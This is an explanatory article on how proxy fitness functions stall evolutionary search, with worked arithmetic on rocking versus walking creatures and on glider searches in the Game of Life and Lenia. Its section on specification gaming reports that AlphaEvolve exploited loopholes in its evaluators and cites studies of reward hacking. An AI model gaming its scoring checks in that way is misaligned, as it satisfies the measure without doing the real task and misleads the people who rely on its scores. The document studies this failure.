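# Proxy fitness functions that reward intermediate behaviour and stall evolutionary search

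## Fitness functions, proxies and three ways they fail

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches for good designs by imitating breeding. It tries many candidates, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats. Suppose a designer wants a simulated creature that walks, and scores each creature by how much it moves. A creature that rocks back and forth on the spot can score well without going anywhere, and the program may keep breeding creatures that rock more for as long as it runs.

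The fitness function gives each candidate a score, which determines how many offspring the candidate has and so guides the whole search. Designers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they score a proxy instead. The trouble with the rocking creature comes from the difference between the proxy and what the designers wanted.

### The evolutionary loop

The smallest useful example breeds strings of ones and zeros. Take the fitness function to be the number of ones in the string, an exercise that Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, list under the name Counting Ones. Lentz and Espeleta (2023), in *Evolving Mobile Agents in Conway's Game of Life*, set out the standard procedure for such strings, and with a population of four it goes like this:

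1. Make four random strings, say 101101, 110100, 010010 and 000001.
2. Score them. They have 4, 3, 2 and 1 ones.
3. Draw two parents at random, with better odds for higher scores (selection). If the odds are proportional to the score, 101101 has a 40% chance at each draw and 000001 has 10%.
4. Cut both parents at the same place and swap the ends (crossover). Cutting 101101 and 110100 in the middle gives 110101 and 101100.
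5. Flip each bit with some small probability (mutation). If the third bit of 110101 flips, the result is 111101, which scores 5, more than any string in the first population.
6. When there are four offspring, let them replace their parents and go back to step 2.

The candidates can be anything that a computer can copy and alter. *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes the same cycle for animated creatures. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs it on computer programs. A language model takes some of the better programs and writes altered versions. The fitness function is a fixed piece of code, called the evaluator, that runs each version and scores it.

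We can picture the scores as a landscape in which similar candidates lie close together and height represents the score. Selection favours higher ground, so a population tends to climb. Counting Ones has an easy landscape, unlike most real tasks. Its only peak is 111111, and every other string has a neighbour, one flip away, that scores one point more.

### Why designers score a proxy

In Counting Ones, the score and the goal are the same. In other problems, the designer usually needs a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal.

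One reason is that the goal is hard to measure. For example, a search for something that walks well may need to score the distance between start and finish instead. Sometimes an exact measure exists but takes too long to compute thousands of times. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a procedure that rebuilds a graph (a set of points and the lines between them) from a deck of cards, each showing the graph with one point missing. Checking exactly whether two cards show the same graph is slow, so some early runs compared a short code for each card. Different graphs can share a code, so a procedure could match the codes and still get the graphs wrong. Bérczi later switched to exact comparison, at least for the smaller graphs.

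The other reason is that early candidates almost never reach the goal. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, give the example of a robot that must find objects, pick them up and carry them to a nest. The obvious score is the number of objects at the nest when time runs out. But the first robots have random controllers that can't steer, recognise an object or find the nest, so practically all of them score zero and selection has no differences to act on. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem, and they usually get round it by scoring an earlier step, such as getting close to an object.

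Getting close to an object is an intermediate behaviour, better than doing nothing but short of the goal of collecting it. It may also be a stepping stone, meaning that small changes to a robot that approaches objects lead towards one that collects them. Whether rocking is a stepping stone to walking depends on the creature's body. In some bodies, adding a slight lean turns the rocking into a shuffle, which can then become a walk, while in others every small change makes the rocking worse.

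### Misplaced optimum, local optimum and plateau

If lying still scores 0, walking 5 and rocking 8, the fitness function has a misplaced optimum, because rocking scores highest when the goal is walking. A longer run or a larger population makes the problem worse by raising the chance that the search finds rocking. The designer has to change the score so that walking scores highest.

Now suppose rocking scores 3, every slight variation on it scores 1 or 2, and walking scores 10. The score ranks the goal first, but rocking is a local optimum because it beats all its near variants. No series of small improvements leads from rocking to walking. The designer can keep the same score and widen the search with larger mutations, fresh starts or a more varied population. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar effect with AlphaEvolve. Runs that used only the strongest language models sometimes did worse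 than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones, and they suggest that the cheaper models' ideas, though poorer on average, added variety. A designer can also add points for behaviours between rocking and walking, if those behaviours are known.

Finally, suppose walking scores 10 and everything else scores 0. This creates a plateau, a region where all variants score the same, so selection can't favour any of them. If one candidate in a million can walk, a population of 100 that runs for 50 generations tests 5,000 candidates and has about a 0.5% chance of including a walker. A wider search would still be guesswork, because the score doesn't distinguish variants that are close to walking from those that aren't. A score with finer grades would. Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem that involved arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. The natural score counts the cylinders that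 touch, but two cylinders can move from far apart to almost touching without changing the count. A score based on the distances between them worked better and faster.

Plateaus can also appear late. Nelson and colleagues observe that robot populations often improve for a while and then level off because the fitness function no longer distinguishes one controller from another.

These failures all flatten the graph of best score over time in much the same way. Where someone can build an example of the goal by hand, scoring it is a quick test. If a handmade walker scores less than the rockers, the optimum is misplaced. If it scores more, comparing the rockers with their near variants can separate the other two failures. The variants score lower than the rockers at a local optimum and the same on a plateau.

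### The dilemma of partial credit

Fixing a plateau can cause the other two failures. If a fitness function rewards only the final goal, early candidates all score about the same, so selection has no differences to act on. Rewarding partial success as well lets the search make progress, but it may then stop at partial success. The designer of the rocking creature rewarded movement because it is part of walking, and the creature evolved to move without walking.

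Nelson and colleagues also point out that the more a designer writes into the score about how to do the task, the more the search merely refines the designer's own plan, when the point of using evolution was to find something the designer had not thought of. They suggest a two-phase compromise. The designer rewards partial success until the robots can do the whole task badly but detectably, then switches to a score that counts only success or failure, with the robots competing against one another so that the task keeps getting harder.

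Bérczi's graph experiments show another way out. The score there was a weighted sum,

S = w₁ × (share of cards that match) + w₂ × (agreement in the number of lines at each point) + w₃ × (agreement in the total number of lines),

where each quantity in brackets runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the goal. The other two are partial credit, and Bérczi found them essential in early generations, when matching cards were too rare to guide the search. The first weight was much the largest, so that no gain in partial credit could make up for a loss on the goal. How much larger it must be follows from the arithmetic. With n cards, each extra match adds w₁/n to the score, so the guarantee holds if w₂ + w₃ is less than w₁/n. For a graph of 20 points, the two small weights together must come to less than a twentieth of the large one.

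The score has a second, perhaps more important, safeguard. A correctly rebuilt graph also has the right number of lines, so it earns full marks on every term and remains the optimum. A search could still get stuck at a local optimum, on a graph with the right counts and the wrong structure, but this one did not stay stuck. After about two days it had produced a procedure that rebuilt all 1,420 test graphs in one of the two families that Bérczi studied. Rewarding a creature for movement lacks this safeguard, because a creature that walks does not necessarily move more than one that rocks.

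### Specification gaming and reward

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. In one example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping raises the bottom face about as far as stacking does and is much easier.

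That arm was trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolved. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and is repeatedly adjusted to make high reward more likely. An evolutionary algorithm scores whole candidates and copies the better ones, whereas reinforcement learning typically adjusts a single agent. But Vié and colleagues are right to treat fitness and reward as closely related. Both methods push up a number, and the designer's intention counts only as far as that number reflects it. More generally, under Goodhart's law (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), a measure that people use as a target tends to stop being a good measure.

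Krakovna and colleagues also note that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed. This is another case of the misplaced optimum, so stronger search methods do not solve the problem. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in their evaluators. Some arose because the evaluator checked only a discrete version of a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another study with AlphaEvolve, concludes that nobody can interpret an evolved result without knowing the test cases, penalties and tie-breakers used to score it.

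*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, has a stricter definition. Under it, a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected score on the proxy can never lower the expected score on the true objective. The proxy that gives 5 points for walking and 8 for rocking fails this test, because a creature that switches from walking to rocking scores higher but covers less distance. A score that rewards only the goal passes, but it can still leave a search on a plateau from the first generation to the last.

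### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Much of the evidence about evolutionary searches that go wrong is anecdotal. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected anecdotes for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) by writing to the mailing lists of researchers who run evolution on computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 people. The contributors became co-authors, so the accounts come from those who ran the experiments.

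The collection's 32 examples fall into four groups. Only one group, on misspecified fitness functions, deals directly with scores that rewarded the wrong thing, including the score that produced creatures that fell over instead of walking. The others cover simulator bugs, results that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, and resemblances to living things.

The collection shows that the failure recurs. It appeared in different laboratories, on tasks as different as lens design and program repair, and among people who knew the method well. The collection cannot show how often the failure occurs, because the organisers asked for surprises and then picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common, and they think its most frequent form is probably a gap between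 the intended and the actual target of selection. They are experienced and may well be right, but they leave the question of frequency to a future survey.

Ordinary research papers err in the other direction, by underreporting failures. Nelson and colleagues note that most failed attempts to produce a working robot controller were probably never published, and Lehman and colleagues say that authors customarily report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. Adding up the lists doesn't help either, because the same story may appear in more than one. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, but they drew partly on existing lists.

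## A worked example: displacement sampled at intervals

A sensible-looking way of measuring movement can produce scores like 8 for rocking and 5 for walking. The following example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

A creature lives on a line. Every 10 steps of simulated time, the program records its position. At the end of the run, the program adds up the distances between successive records and ignores their direction:

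score = |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|,

where x₀ is the starting position and xₙ the last one. A designer could easily choose this score. It costs almost nothing to compute, and it gives credit to a creature that walks to a wall, turns round and walks back.

Suppose one creature, the walker, moves 0.2 units per step, so it earns 2 points per ten-step interval. Another, the rocker, swings between +3 and −3 and is at the opposite end each time its position is recorded, so it earns 6. After 100 steps, the rocker has 60 points and the walker has 20. Their net travel, the last position minus the first, is 0 for the rocker and 20 for the walker.

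### The timing of the records

The rocker's 60 points depend on when the records fall. Call the time it takes to swing out and back its period. Here are four rockers that all start at +3 and swing smoothly as far as −3:

| Period (steps) | Positions at successive records | Distance covered per interval | Score per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3, +3, +3, +3 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | +3, +3, +3, +3 | 12 | 0 |
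| 20 | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | +3, 0, −3, 0 | 3 | 3 |

A rocker whose period equals the sampling interval is back where it started at every record, so it scores zero, although it moves twice as far as the one that scores 6. A period of twice the interval gives the highest score, because the creature is at the opposite end of its swing at each successive record. A few faster rockers get the same score, such as one that makes one and a half full swings per interval.

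A rocker's score also depends on where its swing starts. A rocker with a period of 20 that passes through the middle at every record scores 0, and one that is slightly off the middle scores slightly more. Selection can act on these small differences, so a population of rockers would gradually synchronise its swings with the recording times. The designer can test for this by scoring the same runs again with a record every 20 steps, which drops the rocker from 60 to 0 and leaves the walker at 20.

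Changing the interval permanently is a weaker remedy. With a record every 20 steps, the search can find rockers with a period of 40, which score 30 points in 100 steps. Recording at random times doesn't solve the problem either. A smooth rocker recorded at random points of its swing averages about 2.4 per interval, still more than the walker's 2. Shorter intervals make things worse, because the rocker can score on more swings in the same time. Longer intervals help, because the rocker can score at most 6 in an interval of any length, while the walker scores 0.2 for every step. The walker therefore scores more once the interval is longer than 30 steps.

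The sampling interval also matters when biologists estimate how far an animal walks by adding up straight lines between recorded positions. *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data* points out that the sum always falls short unless the animal moved in straight lines between records. In the simulations of *Camera traps and GPS telemetry can provide similar estimates of daily travel*, the sum was less than half the true distance when records were two hours or more apart, but too high at intervals of two minutes or less because of errors in the positions. Ranacher, Brunauer and colleagues (2015), in *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are*, prove that such errors make the recorded distance between two points larger on average than the true one, except in special cases such as identical errors at both points. A simulator can supply exact positions,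 but a robot in a laboratory, tracked by an inaccurate camera, could earn points while standing still.

### From rocking to walking in small steps

A search has to pass through the creatures between the rocker and the walker. Let s run from 0 to 1, and let creature s swing 3(1 − s) units to either side of a point that moves 0.2s units per step. The creature is the rocker at s = 0 and the walker at s = 1. As s grows, it rocks less and drifts faster.

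From one record to the next, the swing contributes 6(1 − s), forwards and backwards in turn, and the drift contributes 2s, always forwards. The distance between records is therefore the sum of the two contributions in one interval and their difference in the next. The average of the sum and the difference of two quantities is the larger of the two, so

score per interval = the larger of 6(1 − s) and 2s.

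At s = 0.5, for example, the distances alternate between 4 and 2, which makes 3 on average.

This score starts at 6, falls to 1.5 at s = 0.75 and recovers to 2 at s = 1. The goal scores a third as much as the rocker, so this is a misplaced optimum. The small recovery at the end could mislead a designer into thinking the score is sound, because a population that starts with handmade walkers may well keep walking, since all the near variants score less. A mutation must lower s by more than a third to produce a creature that outscores the walker.

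If the walker is five times as fast, it covers 10 units per interval and the second term becomes 10s. The walker now scores 10 and the rocker 6, so the score ranks them correctly. But between rocking and walking, the score falls from 6 to 3.75 at s = 0.375 and doesn't return to 6 until s = 0.6, so rocking is now a local optimum. The slow walker gets the same curve if the designer lengthens the interval to 50 steps and the rocker slows its swing to match, so the longer interval makes walking the global optimum but leaves rocking as a local one.

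All of this assumes that mutations are small. If an offspring's s can differ from its parent's by at most 0.1, every changed offspring of a rocker scores less than the rocker. If the change instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of a jump from 0 past 0.6 is about one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about one in 740, and a population of 100 rockers that runs for 50 generations would make the jump about seven times on average. But most mutations that large would probably wreck a creature with dozens of parameters.

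Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, work out what such a valley costs two kinds of search. A search that never accepts a worse score has to clear the valley in one jump. On strings of n bits, where each bit flips with probability 1/n, the chance of jumping to one particular string i flips away is

(1/n)ⁱ × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

so each extra flip makes the jump roughly n times rarer. The time this search needs depends on the length of the valley, counted over all the points that score less than the start. In the example, that is the stretch from 0 to 0.6.

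A search that sometimes accepts a worse score can cross the valley, and the time this takes depends mainly on the valley's depth, which here is 6 − 3.75 = 2.25. The Metropolis algorithm, for instance, accepts a drop of size d with probability e^(−αd), where the designer sets α. If α is 1 and s changes in steps of 0.05, each step down lowers the score by 0.3 points, and the algorithm accepts it 74% of the time.

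*The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Dang and Lehre, 2026) extends the comparison to a much wider range of problems on bit strings. It proves that searches that always keep their best candidates can need exponential time on some mildly deceptive problems, even with large mutations or crossover. Well-tuned searches that can lose their best candidates can solve such problems in a time that grows only as a power of the string's length. The paper also shows that where false peaks are common and the valleys have few ways through, some problems defeat every search that is guided only by scores.

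None of this helps the slow walker, because on its landscape the rocker is the highest point.

### Bonuses for the slow walker

An obvious patch for the slow walker is a special-case bonus that keeps the old score and adds B points for each unit of net travel. Creature s travels 2s units per interval, so

score per interval = the larger of 6(1 − s) and 2s, plus 2Bs.

The walker now earns 2 + 2B and the rocker still earns 6, so walking scores higher once B exceeds 2. A population of rockers, however, has to start with a small increase in s. Near s = 0, the creature loses rocking points at a rate of 6 per unit of s and gains bonus points at a rate of 2B, so a small increase raises the score only if B exceeds 3. With B between 2 and 3, rocking is no longer the global optimum but is still a local one, and the best score in the population stays as flat as before.

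The table gives the score per interval at four points along the way, for this bonus and for two other repairs.

| Fitness function | s = 0 (rocker) | s = 0.1 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 (walker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 6 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Original plus bonus, B = 2.5 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.25 | 7 |
| Original plus bonus, B = 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Original plus bonus, B = 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 10 |
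| Original plus one payment of 50 for travelling 15 units | 6 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Net displacement alone | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2 |

At B = 3 the gains and losses cancel, and the first three quarters of the way is a plateau. B = 2.5 is the misleading case, because a designer who compares a hand-built walker with the rocker finds that the walker scores 7 and the rocker 6, and may conclude that the repair has worked. Also scoring a rocker that drifts slightly would reveal the problem.

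The failure of a one-off bonus is harder to fix. Suppose the program adds 50 points to the score of any creature that ends the run at least 15 units from its start. Over ten intervals creature s travels 20s units, so the bonus begins at s = 0.75. The walker totals 20 + 50 = 70 and beats the rocker's 60. But the creature at s = 0.1 travels only 2 units, gets no bonus and totals 54. The first step away from the rocker therefore still lowers the score by 6 points, as it did without the bonus. Raising the bonus to 500 would not change that, because no creature near the rocker receives it.

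Moving the threshold too close to the start lets a rocker outscore the walker. With the threshold at 1 unit, a rocker that barely drifts (s = 0.05) scores 57 + 50 = 107 points against the walker's 70, because it gets the whole bonus and keeps most of its points from rocking. For the walker to win, 60(1 − s) must be less than 20 at the threshold, so the threshold has to lie beyond 13.3 units, two thirds of the distance the walker covers. A single threshold therefore repairs this score only if one mutation can cover two thirds of the way from rocker to walker. A stepped bonus can repair it with smaller mutations. Adding 4 points for every whole unit of net travel comes close to B = 4, and it works if mutations are large enough to reach the first step, at s = 0.05.

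### Scoring net displacement

It is simpler to drop the original score and use net displacement alone. Creature s then earns 2s per interval, and every small increase in s adds the same amount, starting with the first. In the formula, the designer only has to remove the bars that ignore direction:

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀.

Every position in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. A swing forwards adds 6 points and the swing back subtracts them. Potential-based shaping in reinforcement learning calculates its extra rewards in the same way, from changes in a fixed score assigned to each state.

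*Evolution Gym* (2022), a set of benchmark tasks for simulated soft robots, uses the signed sum for walking. At each time step the reward is the robot's change in forward position, and a robot that reaches the end of the terrain gets 1 extra point. This is also a threshold bonus, but it is safe because the signed sum already rewards progress towards the threshold. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) uses two of these walking tasks and also subtracts 0.01 points per time step to encourage robots to finish sooner.

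Another of the benchmark's tasks, knocking a beam off its pegs, does reward movement regardless of direction. Part of the reward is the absolute distance the beam moves at each step, with vertical movement counting three times as much as horizontal. In principle, a robot that shook the beam up and down would keep receiving reward.

Direction matters for the total as well as for the separate terms. Suppose the run stops after nine intervals. The rocker starts at +3 and ends at −3, so its net displacement is −6. The signed score rises steadily from −6 as s increases. If the designer counts only the size of the displacement, the rocker scores +6 for ending up behind its start, and the first steps towards walking lower the score until it reaches 0 at s = 0.25. A longer run narrows this dip until an ordinary mutation can jump across it, because the swing adds at most 6 units while the walker's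 distance keeps growing.

A fitness function can also penalise path length instead of rewarding it. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) samples each robot's position five times a second to estimate the length of its path, then subtracts a tenth of that length from a score for reaching targets. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) includes a term that is highest when the path is no longer than the straight line from start to finish.

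In the example, net displacement minus a tenth of the sampled path gives the rocker −6 and the walker 18. The size of the penalty needs some care, because a large one can make an inefficient early gait score worse than standing still. At a tenth, such a gait outscores standing still as long as its sampled path is less than ten times its net displacement, but at a half the path must be less than twice the net displacement.

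### What net displacement misses

Net displacement works in the example because some creatures walk a little and others walk a little further. A real search may have no such intermediate steps. In *EvoCraft*, Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve moving machines in Minecraft, a video game where players build flying machines out of pistons, slime blocks and power sources. Fitness was how far a structure's centre of mass had moved after ten seconds. A minimal flying machine moves 17 blocks in that time, but the best evolved machines moved 0.2 blocks, because a piston pushed part of the structure aside once and then everything stopped.

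The score ranked the goal highest by a factor of 85. But a flying machine needs several parts in the right arrangement, and a machine with only most of them does not travel most of the distance. The closest the search could get to travel was a single push, which does not seem to have led to anything better. The task was possible, since later experiments evolved flying machines in Minecraft, most reliably with a search that deliberately keeps a varied collection of designs.

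A fall also counts as displacement. If a uniform pole 10 units tall topples about its base, its centre ends up 5 units to one side. The slow walker needs 25 steps to get that far, so the pole scores higher in a run of 20 steps and much lower in a run of 100. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes a four-legged robot with tall, heavy legs that was prone to falling. The fitness function used distance walked, because rewarding speed often produces robots that sprint briefly and fall. It also included a measure of stability, because rewarding distance alone tends to favour steady walking but does not guarantee it.

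In a second Minecraft experiment, Grbic and colleagues evolved towers towards a gold block 10 blocks above, 10 north and 10 west of the base. They scored each tower by the distance from the gold to its nearest block, and a tower reached the gold within 13 generations. Growth was the aim there, but the same score would be a poor proxy for travel, because a structure can improve it by growing.

The centre of mass has a similar weakness. If a row of cells grows by 0.4 cells per step at its front while its rear stays put, its centre moves 0.2 cells per step, the same speed as the slow walker. After 100 steps, both have a net displacement of 20 cells. To tell them apart, the designer would also have to record the position of the rear end, which moves 20 cells in the walker and none in the row.

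## Evolving patterns that travel in the Game of Life and Lenia

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a value. At every step, all the cells update their values at once, by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. The cells themselves never move, so travel and growth are easy to confuse. A pattern travels when cells ahead of it switch on and cells behind it switch off. If the cells behind stay on, the pattern has grown instead, but its centre has still shifted.

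The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns, called still lifes, never change, such as the block, a square of four live cells. Oscillators change but stay in place, such as the blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. The glider travels, passing through four shapes before it reappears one cell further along the diagonal. According to Catagolue's *Glider (xq4_153)*, an entry in an online catalogue of patterns, it has five live cells throughout.

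### A bonus meant to exclude still lifes

In a small project for an undergraduate course, Lentz and Espeleta tried to evolve starting patterns that travel like gliders. They used a population of 20 and defined fitness as the average of a movement score and a growth score.

The movement score follows the pattern's centre, the average position of its live cells. At each step, the program compares the direction of the latest displacement with the direction of the one before:

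step score = 1 − (angle between the two displacements) / 180°.

A pattern that keeps straight on gets 1, a right-angled turn gets 0.5 and a full reversal gets 0, so rocking earns nothing. A step on which the centre stays put earns nothing either. The program counts a step as good if it scores above 0.95, which means a turn of less than 9°, and uses the number of good steps as a multiplier:

movement score = average step score × (1 + good steps) / (1 + all steps).

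The multiplier is meant to reward persistence. A pattern with 100 good steps scores about 100 times as much as one whose 100 steps all fall just short of good.

The growth score has the same form but compares the number of live cells with the number at the start. A step scores 1 if the two numbers are equal and less the more they differ. A step counts as good only if the number is 5% to 20% above the starting number or 5% to 15% below it. Lentz and Espeleta excluded numbers closer to the starting number so that the score would not favour still lifes.

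The gap also excludes the glider. A pattern that starts as a glider always has five cells, so each step scores 1 and no step is good, as with a still life. If it starts with a different number of cells and becomes a lone glider, it still can't get the growth bonus, because five is 125% of four and 83% of six, both outside the ranges.

A still life can earn it, because the program compares each cell count with the count at the start of the run, not at the previous step. Suppose the starting pattern is a block, a boat (a still life of five cells) and one distant stray cell. The stray cell has no neighbours and dies at once. The nine cells left are motionless and make up 90% of the starting number, so every remaining step counts as good. The table shows the results of applying the published pseudocode to this pattern and three others over 100 steps, on a board large enough that the parts never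 meet.

| Starting pattern | Movement score | Growth score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Glider | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Boat, block and stray cell | 0 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| Glider, block and stray cell | 0.008 | 0.900 | 0.454 |

The lone glider, the goal of the search, scores about a fiftieth as much as a motionless pattern that lost one cell. When a block and a stray cell are also present, replacing the boat with a glider raises fitness by less than 1%. Lentz and Espeleta picked parents with probability proportional to fitness, so the pattern with the glider would be only slightly more likely to be picked than the one with the boat.

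The glider's movement score is low because its centre zigzags. The centre's direction turns by about 27° and 63° alternately from one step to the next, so no step is good. Recording the centre every fourth step would fix this, because the glider would then move one cell along the same diagonal each time and every step would score 1. The recording interval also distorted the score in the rocker-and-walker example, but there it suited the creature's cycle and gave the wrong behaviour a high score.

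The results fit this arithmetic. The search often returned still lifes, and it produced the target behaviour only in runs of at least 30,000 steps, with one new pattern added per step. Lentz and Espeleta also report that the movement score worked well alone and that problems became more common when they added the growth score. They attribute these problems to the similarity between still lifes and gliders. The pseudocode suggests a more specific cause, which is that a special-case bonus excluded the goal along with the behaviour it was meant to exclude, and then let that behaviour back in. They do not say how many runs succeeded, so the project is better evidence of how such a bonus can go wrong than of how often it does.

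### Gliders without a reward for motion

In an earlier student project, from 2015, gliders appeared almost at once under a score that did not include movement. In *Evolving Novel Cellular Automaton Seeds Using Computational Pattern Producing Networks (CPPN)*, Wolper and Abraham evolved small networks that generate starting patterns. Their board wrapped around, so anything leaving one edge came back at the opposite one. They wanted complex oscillators or, better still, something like a glider gun, which keeps producing new gliders.

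Wolper and Abraham first rewarded the time it took for the board to become completely still. The search produced small still lifes, sometimes with a few blinkers. A single blinker earns the maximum reward because it keeps the board from ever becoming still. They then added a reward for the number of live cells at the end, hoping for larger structures. The search produced bands of live cells that swept up and down the board forever, which is possible only because the board wraps.

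For their last version, they rewarded the time before the board began to repeat every two steps, which ruled out blinkers, and subtracted points for live cells, which made the bands expensive. The formula was

score = (share of the run before repetition) − ½ × (share of cells live at the end).

A lone glider keeps circling a wrapped board and never settles into a two-step cycle. On a 20-by-20 board it loses 5/800 of a point, so it scores 0.994. Gliders took over within a generation or two, and 47 of 50 generations ended with a lone glider as the best result.

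Gliders often appear in random patterns, so a search for them usually finds one quickly. The two projects differed mainly in whether a glider, once found, scored well enough to survive selection. The comparison is loose because the projects also used different boards and ways of generating patterns.

For Wolper and Abraham, though, gliders were an intermediate result, and the final score worked against the gun they hoped for, because it penalises live cells and a gun adds five with every glider it fires. They point to another obstacle: on a wrapped board, the gliders come back round and destroy the gun. They also concede that they edited most of their scores to get particular results. Each edit removed the previous winner without making a gun more likely. When they switched to a search that favours patterns unlike those already found, the best pattern was a complex oscillator in 10 of 50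 generations, but no gun appeared.

### Conserving mass in Flow-Lenia

Bert Wang-Chak Chan created Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. A cell can hold any value from 0 to 1. At each step, the program takes a weighted average of the values in rings around the cell, and a bell-shaped growth function turns that average into a number between −1 and 1. The cell then changes by a small fraction of that number. Some rules produce "creatures", which are compact, gliding patterns that look like microscopic animals. Most rules produce patterns that vanish or "explode" (spread across the whole grid).

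Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2022), in *Flow-Lenia*, wanted creatures that travel in a straight line. They evolved the starting pattern and the parameters of the rule together, with this fitness function:

fitness = distance between the centre of mass at step 0 and at step 400.

This score, net displacement, dealt with the rocker in the worked example but failed in the original Lenia. The search was unstable and found only exploding patterns. The score does not prevent this, because a pattern that spreads faster on one side shifts its centre of mass, as a row of cells does when it grows only at the front.

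Plantec and colleagues changed the automaton instead of the score. In Flow-Lenia, the total of all the cell values, called the mass, never changes. The growth function now determines how attractive each place is, rather than creating or destroying matter. Matter flows towards the more attractive places, and a second flow pushes it out of crowded cells so that it can't all collect at one point.

With the mass fixed, the centre can shift 20 cells only if the matter has moved 20 cells in that direction on average. A pattern can no longer shift its centre by growing new matter at the front, so the same formula becomes a much better proxy for travel. The formula still doesn't require a creature to stay in one piece, but most patterns in Flow-Lenia do. In a longer paper on Flow-Lenia, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) ran 105 random sets of rule parameters in both Flow-Lenia and Lenia. Most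 produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia and empty or exploding ones in Lenia.

The search in Flow-Lenia found good travellers when it used two channels, or kinds of matter. The best creature moved by attraction and repulsion between the two. With one channel, the same search failed at first, but a longer run of around 5,000 generations found creatures that travelled about as well. The poor early results therefore came from a slow search rather than a fitness score with its optimum in the wrong place. In another experiment, the researchers used the same score but surrounded the creature with randomly placed walls, and obtained one that could squeeze through and find its way out.

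They also wanted creatures that could turn, and for these they used a different score:

fitness = (distance from step 0 to step 200) + (distance from step 200 to step 400) + (angle between the two displacements).

A creature scores highest by going out fast, turning round and coming back fast. It may end up where it started, in which case its straight-line score would be zero. The sum of the two distances is the sampled path length from the worked example, with position recorded every 200 steps. That measure was a bad proxy for travelling away, but here Plantec and colleagues wanted creatures to go out and back, and the best one did so repeatedly, with straight runs between half-turns.

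They counted the angle as 0 if either displacement was below a threshold. Coordinates in this system run from −0.5 to 0.5, so neither distance can exceed about 1.4, while a half-turn is worth 3.1 in radians or 180 in degrees. Without the threshold, a creature could earn most of the points by trembling in place.

### Extra terms for steady mass and survival

Changing the world is an option only for someone who is free to change it. A researcher who wants gliders in the original Lenia has to deal with exploding patterns in the score or in the search. Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability*, did so with a score in three parts:

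- a reward for displacement of the centre of mass, to get motion
- a penalty for changes in the average cell value, to stop patterns from exploding or fading
- a severe penalty for disappearing altogether.

The last term is needed because a small creature on a large grid contributes little to the average, so the second term alone would penalize its disappearance only slightly. An explosion, by contrast, can change the average a great deal.

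The penalty for changes in the average approximates Flow-Lenia's conservation of mass. Flow-Lenia makes it impossible for a pattern to gain mass, whereas Davis and Bongard's method only lowers the pattern's score for doing so. An exploding pattern could still score well if the reward for displacement were large enough, so whether the penalty solves the problem depends on how the two terms are weighted.

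Davis and Bongard tested it on 17 Lenia rules from an existing collection and found gliders under all of them. Their task was easier than the one where search failed in Plantec and colleagues' comparison, because they held each rule fixed and evolved only the starting pattern. Under a rule already known to support creatures, the search only has to find one. They also found gliders under five new rules. Four of these came from searches for rules under which some patterns die out and others persist, and the fifth came from random evolution.

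Faldor and Cully (2024), in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, replaced the penalties with a rule that discards any pattern that vanishes, explodes or spreads too widely, however fast it moves. A rule this strict could leave a search with nothing to select from if nearly every early candidate broke it. Faldor and Cully started from variations on a creature Chan had already found, so the search had a pattern that already survived to build on.

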